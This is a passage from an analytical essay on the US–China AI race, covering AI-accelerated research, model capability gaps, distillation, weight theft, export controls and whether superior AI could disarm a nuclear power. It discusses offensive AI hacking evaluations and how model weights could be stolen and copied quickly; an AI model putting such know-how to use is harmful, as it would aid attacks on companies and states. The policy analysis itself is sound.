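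The chess example is weaker than it looks because Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a straight line in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad's point about ideas is harder to answer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has needed more and more research effort. Software could be an exception only because better software also supplies more researchers. That possibility doesn't justify Good's certainty, and whether software is an exception depends on how much AI adds to research.

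### How much AI speeds up AI research

Most of the evidence comes from AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) begins with public tests, including CORE-Bench, in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is much easier than discovering one, so Anthropic also gave figures from inside the company.

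Cunningham and colleagues collect several figures on AI use and productivity at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, the company's Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for its models of the year before. Staff told Anthropic that AI made them about four times as productive. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months.

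All of these figures are self-reported, and some measure activity more than progress. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without making AI improve eight times as fast. In reviewing Anthropic's risk assessment, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also points out that it is difficult to get well-calibrated survey answers to this kind of question, as METR's earlier research had shown. Technical workers METR surveyed in 2026 estimated gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, though they were a different group and were also judging themselves. The review adds that AI could speed up research a great deal before it automates all of it, so the absence of full automation is little reassurance.

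Speeding up one part of research can also move the bottleneck to another. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic could not review code as fast as AI wrote it. If writing code takes half of research time and AI makes it ten times faster, research as a whole becomes only 1.8 times faster. Even if AI wrote code instantly, research would be at most twice as fast until another part sped up.

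Cunningham and colleagues examine whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. By their estimate, making algorithms 1% more efficient raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. They assume that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient, because effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. For the feedback to sustain itself, the extra 0.065 points would then have to increase research effort by at least 1%. A one-point gain, the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, would have to increase it by about 15%.

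The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had little clear effect on engineers' productivity. If AI now makes them four times as productive, each point has added about 9% to their productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would mean about 4% a point. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, though they think the effect of each point is growing.

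But the other inputs are just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues take the growth of algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 study, but also mention a 2026 estimate of a tenfold increase each year. If that estimate is right and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% is above it. If research effort has grown faster than they assume, as OpenAI's hundredfold figure might suggest, the threshold rises again. Their calculation is good evidence that the feedback is near the range where it would matter, but weak evidence about whether it is above the threshold.

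Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow or brief. AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in coding, mathematics and making software run faster. A leader could pull far ahead in these fields but hardly at all in messier work that a country also needs. Some improvements also soon reach a limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, research can at most double its speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", and a follower could close much of the gap whenever a spurt ended.

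Compute may also limit the feedback. About 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its products, so extra AI researchers might have to wait for chips. Some evidence also suggests that better algorithms help most in very large training runs. If so, a country with more chips would gain more from a new algorithm than a rival with fewer chips, even if the rival stole it. This dependence on compute would strengthen America's position for as long as it had more chips, but it would also slow an intelligence explosion that relied on software alone.

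Cunningham and colleagues still warn that a small difference in skill between companies or countries could become a large difference in power if progress did accelerate. The METR study described earlier found that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before. If capability had previously doubled every year, a six-month lead would now make the leader's AI 2 times as capable as the follower's instead of 1.4 times, assuming the follower got no research help from its own AI. That advantage is noticeable but far smaller than a factor of 64.

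A government would have trouble telling whether much more was coming, because measurements of AI are rough. Ord argues that even an accurate measurement over a few months could not settle the question, because returns might rise or fall later. He suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training, because an explosion depends heavily on how short those times can get.

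## How far behind China is, and how followers catch up

Evaluators who measure the gap in time mostly find that the best Chinese models of 2026 came out four to eight months after the American models they matched. Other evaluators found hardly any gap. The size of the gap matters for premise 3, the claim that the first builder's lead will last or grow, because a speed-up in AI research helps a developer that starts eight months ahead much more than one that starts level with its rival.

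### Almost level or eight months behind

The best-known claim that China has caught up comes from Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which concluded that the gap in model performance "has effectively closed" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). The evidence came from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0, scored 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026). Claude's lead was 39 points, or 2.7%. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-4 led by more than 300 points in May 2023.

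The percentage means very little. Arena scores work like chess ratings and have no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the lead to 1.6% without changing anything about the models. The difference in points is more informative, because it implies how often people prefer one model's answer to the other's. A 39-point lead implies that they prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time, while a 300-point lead implies about 85%. So the gap on this test has narrowed a lot. But when two models both answer everyday questions well, voters can't tell which would do better at a week-long research project.

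Epoch AI, a research group, measures the gap in months instead, using the Capabilities Index described earlier. It finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. Stanford's report, by contrast, finds that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025.

An evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helps explain the disagreement. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had seen. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's own tests it was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI (2026) had committed to its nine tests in advance, and two of them are not public.

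V4 scored 96% or 97% on three competition mathematics tests, slightly beating Opus 4.6 on each. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, it scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. V4 compares better on the mathematics tests partly because they are too easy to separate strong models, and partly because developers prepare for public tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that many companies buy training data aimed at the benchmarks where they are behind. It calls this the industry standard, so the practice inflates American models' scores too, but a follower that wants to appear level has more to gain from it.

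The same caution applies to a more recent estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, which The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported in October. It put Chinese models only 3% behind, down from 15% earlier in the year, by comparing DeepSeek's score of 81.1 on a test called LiveBench with Anthropic's 83.4. When the leader's score is already this high, the gap in scores has to shrink as the follower improves, even if the follower still reaches each score just as many months after the leader.

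CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so an outside check is useful. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model on 70 short tasks and a model nearly seven months old on longer attacks against simulated networks. AISI had found gaps of six to ten months in 2025, so China had gained some ground, at least in hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found similar gaps between GLM-5.2 and American models, of four months on cyber tasks and six months overall.

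All these tests compare models that evaluators can access. Nobody outside the companies knows how far ahead or behind their unreleased models are.

### Open-weight models are not the same as Chinese models

News reports often conflate China's lag with that of open-weight models. The two groups overlap a great deal, but ByteDance keeps its best models closed and some American companies publish theirs. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its average for Chinese models is seven months, but that goes back to 2023. Most of the leading open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese, and when a Chinese model leads that group, China is no further behind than the group. The two averages probably differ mainly because they cover different periods.

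Epoch AI also puts the open-weight gap at eight points on its index. It has found that the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so eight points would normally take seven months, not four. Both figures can be right if American companies have recently made an unusually large jump. An open-weight model could then match the best model from four months earlier and still be eight points behind the newest one.

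Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, used another method and similarly estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used METR's data on the length of tasks, measured by how long they take a human, that models can complete half the time. It estimated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla's data ended on 1 September, before the newest American restrictions took effect.

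| Measure | Who is behind | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Arena votes, March 2026 (The Next Web) | Best Chinese model | 39 points |
| Capabilities Index since 2023 (Epoch AI) | Chinese models | 7 months on average |
| Nine tests, April 2026 (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Overall ability, July 2026 (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Cyber tasks, 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
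| Capabilities Index since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | Open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 (Mozilla) | Open-weight models | 4.4 months |

### Kimi K3 and the models after it

The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and published its weights soon afterwards. Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the parts of websites and apps that users see). K3 came third on a broader index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

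Even Moonshot's own figures for K3 didn't show that the US lead had gone. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted 35 benchmarks on which the company had published results. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on only 12.

Harder tests showed a wider gap. British and American government evaluators asked K3 to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best American models were able to run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 still completed the whole attack once in ten tries, making it the first open-weight model known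 to do so.

These results were preliminary, and Chinese models did better in a later test of a different skill. In November an Israeli security firm planted flaws in newly built web applications, which no model could have seen in training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating every model from Google, xAI and OpenAI in the test. The firm tested no Anthropic models. Finding flaws in a web application is also easier than taking over a browser, so Chinese models may match US models at ordinary hacking but trail them at the hardest kind.

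By mid-September, K3 had fallen to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index as American companies released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro. In late October, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported that it was fourth, only three points behind the best American model. A month later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave it 47 points, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

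China appeared to fall fifteen points behind in a month because Artificial Analysis had revised its index and Anthropic had a new model. The gap measured in months has been much steadier. Ahmed reports that Epoch put it at six to seven months in November, about its average since 2023. On this evidence, the Chinese companies have kept pace with fast American progress but have not caught up.

### How followers catch up

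To stay about seven months behind a fast leader, Chinese companies have to repeat its progress almost as quickly as it happens. They have several ways to do this, some of which would stop working if American companies didn't release their best models.

The oldest way to catch up is to read the leader's published research. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models in both countries. American companies have since become more secretive, and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did not give the model's size. If American companies stopped publishing, Chinese researchers would still have everything already in print, and they now publish a good deal themselves. According to The Next Web's summary of the Stanford figures, China produces 23% of the world's AI publications. Followers can also get hints from a product on sale, as they did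 when OpenAI's o1 showed that longer reasoning improves results, but they get none from a model that nobody outside the company has heard of.

Open weights are more useful to a follower than a paper because they give it the finished model. In 2024 Reuters found that researchers linked to China's army had built a military chatbot on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. A leader can close this route by not publishing its weights, and the strongest American models are already closed. By 2026 much of the benefit from open weights was going to the United States. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy. Chinese companies can also build on one another's models, so American secrecy would not stop them from sharing progress.

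Distillation has become the most disputed route. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation, and it blamed Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The FBI and two other American agencies made a similar accusation that month. The House report went further and found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3 and credits changes to the model's design. Reuters looked for evidence in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements. Its reporters concluded that Chinese models do learn from the answers of ChatGPT and other American systems, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026).

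None of this shows how much distillation contributes. Better evidence comes from American companies' efforts to block it. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times in November 2026, cited people familiar with the matter who said these defences had slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month and missed the date, partly for this reason. If Z.ai and Moonshot could do as well without distillation, blocking it would hardly have delayed them.

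Moonshot's response also shows how hard it is to close the route. One of the sources said Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. So one company's defences help only if its competitors have them too. Keeping the best models off the market would work better, but companies would lose income, as described earlier.

Distillation may also copy some abilities less well than others. A model can learn from another's answers only what those answers contain, and the public versions of American models have safeguards against dangerous hacking requests. The Decoder says distillation may be one reason for K3's poor results on the browser attacks.

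Secrecy would do less to stop followers from learning through hiring, because people remember what they have learned. Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, both returned to China from the United States. But Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that such cases are misleading. She cites research that tracked 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese AI companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. However, The Next Web reports that the number of AI specialists moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. Fewer arrivals would hurt American research over years, while one researcher who moves with a recent discovery could save a follower months.

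Stealing model weights would be the fastest way to catch up, and a company can't prevent it by keeping a model private, because the weights are still on its servers. Nobody has publicly documented a case in which China stole a leading American model. The closest known case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of secrets about Google's AI chips and data centres while he was working with Chinese companies. Weights have also leaked after a limited release. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers, and someone posted it online within about a week.

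Copying a model takes little time. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware, so they fit on one hard drive. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer them in about three and a half hours, unless the company limited how fast data could leave. But a thief would also need chips to run the model. Mozilla's setup for K3 uses at least 64, and a country that wanted thousands of copies to do AI research would need many more. Theft would therefore eliminate a lead in software but not in compute.

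Finally, repeating an old result keeps getting cheaper. DeepSeek said the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost under $6 million, not counting earlier research. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match today's best model in about two years without buying more chips. At their higher estimate of tenfold a year, it would take one year.

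The measured lag is shorter than either. Chinese companies may put a larger share of their chips into their best models, or the ratio of ten to one may overstate the American advantage. Distillation and borrowed ideas may also be saving Chinese companies time. If American companies kept both their models and their algorithms secret, Chinese companies would have to find the efficiency gains themselves, and the lag could grow from months towards a year or two. This is the strongest reason to think that today's gap understates how large a lead could become, but no American company is currently that secretive.

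### Why the gap might widen

The United States has much more compute than China, and the newest restrictions make it harder for Chinese companies to rent or buy more. No complete count exists. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found about 75% of the computing power in its database in the United States and 15% in China, or five to one, but the database covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips. Scott Alexander's estimate, also rough, is ten to one. Private investment in 2025 was 23 times as high in the United States, at $286 billion against $12 billion, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, though earlier sections described private investment as a poor guide to Chinese spending.

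Changes in how developers train models may make chips matter more. A language model first learns from a huge quantity of text, most of which companies in both countries can take from the internet. It then improves by practising on problems and learning from specialised data. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that this second stage used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and would use 55% by late 2026. She adds that China's industry for producing specialised data is much less developed than America's, and that Chinese companies still buy some of this data. A company short of chips can run fewer rounds of practice and fewer experiments, so it finds fewer improvements of its own.

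Critics of export controls point to China's progress despite them. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks China's gains raise questions about whether the controls are useful, because Chinese researchers have learned to adapt their models to domestic hardware. But the controls had large loopholes until late 2026. Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in other countries. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for the development of Kimi K3. K3's success is therefore weak evidence of how China would do without American chips.

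On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this gap. Under its new rule, foreign data centres need a licence to give Chinese companies computing power equivalent to more than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Operators that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies.

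Moonshot rents most of its computing power and prefers foreign suppliers. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that if it lost those suppliers entirely, the company expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to twelve or more, and Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027. If each new Moonshot model matched an American model that was six months old, going from six months between releases to twelve would increase the company's lag just before its next release from twelve months to eighteen.

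That is a forecast from an unnamed source about one company. Moonshot has already looked for chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Alibaba and ByteDance have large data centres of their own, so the rule may affect them less, and China's position depends on whichever company is ahead at the time. GLM-5.5 is late, but delays of a month or two are common in this industry. The test will be whether Epoch's gap of six or seven months has grown by the middle of 2027.

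Smuggling has weakened the controls too. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Even the median would be a large addition for a country that could make few advanced chips itself. In December 2025 American prosecutors said they had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At about $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, a small fraction of the think tank's median estimate.

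Chinese companies can also replace American chips with domestic ones, though not quickly. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Two months later the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. By November 2026, Ahmed reports, DeepSeek was moving to Huawei again. The controls may well have encouraged this by guaranteeing Huawei customers. If so, they would slow China now but make it less dependent on American chips later.

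Legal chip sales to China have mattered less than either side expected. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the American government. The H200 does calculations more than six times as fast as the H20, previously the best chip China could buy legally. Critics feared that the sales would give away much of the American lead, but China has ordered few H200s, as Bessent noted. The American advantage in compute has therefore survived partly because China has chosen not to buy many of these chips, a choice Beijing could reverse.

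The evidence suggests that chip constraints have held China back but have not stopped it from keeping pace. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could safely slow down, and none had a clear answer.

### Electricity and factories

China is stronger in other things that AI needs. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, where data centres often wait years for a grid connection. It also installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to CIW.

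Qian doubts that electricity will help China close the gap soon. Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply, and more power can't make up for a shortage of chips. Cheap power does let China use worse chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of the company's chips, and SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that it had nearly twice the computing power of Nvidia's best comparable system but used about four times as much electricity. A country with spare power can accept that trade, but it has to make 384 chips for each system, while Nvidia's system needs only 72.

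China's advantage in electricity helps it little while chips are scarce. If Huawei and its suppliers learned to make good chips in large numbers, China could probably build and power data centres faster than the United States. Learning to do this may take many years, which would be too late to matter if superintelligence arrives in the next two or three. If superintelligence takes until the late 2030s, export controls alone are unlikely to keep China behind. China's factories could matter sooner if the two countries began mass-producing weapons designed by AI.

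## Whether better AI could defeat a nuclear power

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and any of them can threaten to destroy an invader's cities. A country that wanted to rule the world with superintelligence would have to remove that threat or persuade itself to ignore it. The military half of premise 4 therefore depends mostly on whether better AI could make a nuclear arsenal useless. The American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s is a poor precedent, because the Soviet Union had no bomb to retaliate with.

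### From a lead in AI to a disarmed rival

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could let the leading country defeat a nuclear power in stages. First, AI researchers would complete a century of weapons development in less than a decade. AI would also solve robotics, so factories could run and multiply without human workers, and the leader's economy would grow by tens of percent a year. These factories would build weapons in numbers no other country could match, including billions of drones and perhaps thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Finally, the leader would disarm its rival, using better sensors to find its submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones to sabotage its nuclear forces on the ground, and interceptors to stop any missiles it still fired.

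He adds that if the intelligence explosion is very fast, the leader might not need the factories and could rely on superhuman hacking, small drone swarms that threaten enemy leaders, and new biological weapons. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow this down, but he thinks a decisive advantage requires no "godlike advances".

The timing is tighter than he suggests. If a century of progress takes ten years, each year of lead in AI amounts to about ten years of weapons development. Chinese models trail by seven months, which would amount to about six years. A weapons lead of twenty or thirty years would require an AI lead of two or three years.

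Mass-producing weapons would take even longer. If the American economy grew by 30% a year, it would be 1.7 times as large after two years. If China's own boom began then, the United States would keep that gain but would not pull further ahead. China's factories already produce nearly twice as much as America's by value, so American industry would need about two and a half years at this rate to reach China's present output. Aschenbrenner himself allows up to a decade for the leader's economy to dwarf its rivals'. To build overwhelming numbers of weapons, the leader would need either a longer lead than anyone has now or much faster growth.

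### The Gulf War

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition defeated what he calls the fourth-largest army in the world. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died and Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. The ground war lasted 100 hours. He attributes the coalition's victory to a technological lead of twenty to thirty years in guided bombs, sensors, stealth and tank sights, all of which the Iraqis could have understood.

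Technology was probably only part of the reason. The ground war followed more than five weeks of bombing. The political scientist Stephen Biddle pointed out in 1996 that American marines in tanks designed in the 1960s also lost very few people. He argued that Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions, let advanced weapons do far more damage than they would have against a skilled army.

In the same war, coalition aircraft hunted mobile missile launchers, a task closer to what an attack on nuclear forces would involve. Iraq fired almost ninety Scud missiles, many of them from trucks, and the coalition made well over a thousand air strikes to stop them. A survey commissioned by the US Air Force later found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Some of the targets that pilots reported destroying were decoys. Sensors are far better now, and AI can search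 their images much faster than people can, but decoys have improved too.

Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. If two or three of its Scuds had carried nuclear warheads, the coalition's lead in technology would not have saved Tel Aviv or Riyadh.

### What a disarming strike would require

A country can deter a nuclear attack if enough of its weapons would survive to hit back, which strategists call a second-strike capability. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, lists three ways AI might eliminate this capability. AI might find and destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry orders from the rival's leaders, or greatly improve missile defence. An attacker would probably need to combine these.

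Submarines are the hardest targets. The United States has fourteen that carry nuclear missiles, and it always keeps some at sea. Each carries up to twenty missiles, with several warheads on each missile. An attacker would have to find every submarine on patrol and sink them all at almost the same moment, before any captain could fire. It would also have to destroy the bombers and the missiles in silos and, against Russia or China, the launchers that move by road.

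The defences would then have to stop nearly everything that survived. Suppose a country has 300 warheads that could reach the attacker, and each has the same independent chance of surviving the strike and getting past the defences.

| Destroyed in the first strike | Survivors intercepted | Warheads expected to land | Chance that none lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 3 | 5% |
| 95% | 95% | 0.75 | 47% |
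| 99% | 90% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.03 | 97% |

Real failures would happen in groups. An attacker that lost track of one submarine would miss every warhead on board, and a flaw in the interceptors could let through most of the missiles fired. The worst outcomes would therefore be much worse than the averages in the table.

Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024. Israel and its allies said they stopped 99% of about 300 missiles and drones, about half of which were slow drones. That October, Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles, and satellite pictures showed around thirty impacts at one Israeli air base. Both attacks used conventional explosives, but if 300 nuclear warheads were fired, a defence that stopped 99% would still let three through.

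### Fearon's reply

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that AI could overcome these problems. He explains why in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter of a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

Fearon points out that nuclear weapons let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. America has thousands more warheads, yet it has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear programme. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side usually won a conflict between great powers. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker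 country that cares more about the outcome can win. So even a huge economic or conventional military advantage would not let the leader in AI safely conquer a nuclear power.

AI would change this only if it made a disarming strike reliable or a defence nearly perfect. Fearon thinks a strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, from sensors and software to missiles and people. Nobody could rehearse it against the real enemy, so he can't see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the strike's chances of success. He also cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be more than any computer could manage, and that a defender can make the task harder with decoys.

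The rival has many other countermeasures. If AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, countries could keep them in lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai, where an enemy's navy could not follow. They could also build more missiles, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver nuclear weapons by other means. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

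Most of these measures use existing technology, so a country could adopt them without having superintelligence. A country can move its launchers or put out decoys within days, but building new submarines takes years. Fearon's argument is also about well-deployed forces, and China's are more vulnerable than America's. The Pentagon estimated that China had about 600 warheads in 2024. China has only six submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and it has traditionally stored many of its warheads separately from its missiles. It is correcting these weaknesses, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

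A surprise strike that disarmed China is therefore easier to imagine than one that disarmed the United States. A disarming strike looks least likely to work in the case that Americans who want to win the race usually fear, in which China gets superintelligence first and uses it against them.

But nuclear weapons do not protect everything a country cares about. Fearon accepts that AI could help a country seize territory that its opponent would not risk a nuclear war to keep. For example, it might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI would more often favour the defender, because attackers have to cross open ground exposed to better sensors and weapons.

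A country could also stop being a great power while keeping its missiles. IAPS counts China as "near-totally disempowered" if it is no longer a great power, even if the Communist Party still rules it. A large American lead in industry and conventional weapons might bring that about. China would then be somewhat like Russia in the 1990s, much weaker than before but still too dangerous to invade. That would be a great American victory, but not the kind of domination premise 4 describes.

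### What a superintelligence might invent

Fearon mostly discusses methods of attack that people can already imagine. A superintelligence might find others, and Aschenbrenner mentions the possibility of deactivating nuclear weapons remotely. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson (2026) expects that AI exceeding human ability will cause "an immediate and total disruption to strategic thought". The Modern War Institute quotes a report that compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But the Aztecs, unlike a nuclear power, had no means of destroying their attacker's cities.

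Fearon calls this kind of argument Calvinball, after the game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go, because a critic can answer each countermeasure by imagining an AI that defeats it. Fearon adds that anyone who believed AI could be that powerful should want to stop all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary, rather than race to build it, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

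He suggests that a superintelligence couldn't break the laws of physics, or predict which way a general will attack if the choice depends on a private coin toss. It also couldn't reliably forecast a unique event, such as a war, that depends on a vast number of unknown details. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the EA Forum, similarly argues that a superintelligence's inventions would still need a source of energy and might look familiar to us.

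Fearon's limits make it hard for an attacker to be certain of success, but they don't show that an attack would fail. Choosing a submarine's route by coin toss can hide where it will go next week, but not where it is now. A submarine disturbs the water and gives off heat, and no known law of physics rules out sensors good enough to detect this.

Few people know enough about both AI and nuclear deterrence to estimate the odds. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI experts are not experts on nuclear deterrence, and that nuclear experts don't necessarily keep up with AI. LawAI, a research institute, thinks Aschenbrenner could be right but is unsure, because nuclear arsenals might be quite resistant. The evidence suggests that a successful disarming strike in the next few years is unlikely, but doesn't rule it out. Even a small chance is a good reason to invest in decoys, quieter submarines and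 more reliable communications, which would help protect a country no matter who built superintelligence first.

A country might fear such a strike even if nobody could carry it out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that this fear could make governments quick to use their weapons in a crisis.

### Hacking

AI's military potential is most visible in hacking, which needs no new factories. The best American models completed most of the steps in a simulated attack on a company's network run by British and American evaluators (see the previous section).

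OpenAI's 2025 risk framework describes a more dangerous level of skill, called Critical. Roughly, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

Even a model that met this description might not be able to disable a nuclear power. A government and its armed forces depend on many separate systems, and a disarming attack would have to defeat the important ones at the same time. If there were twenty and the attacker had a 90% chance against each, it would defeat them all only about 12% of the time. With a 99% chance against each, it would still fail about 18% of the time.

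The systems that control nuclear weapons are also largely isolated from outside networks, though isolation isn't perfect. The Stuxnet virus, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, reached an isolated Iranian plant and destroyed about a thousand uranium centrifuges. Iran replaced them and went on enriching. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours. Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems as it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but the Ukrainian army kept fighting.

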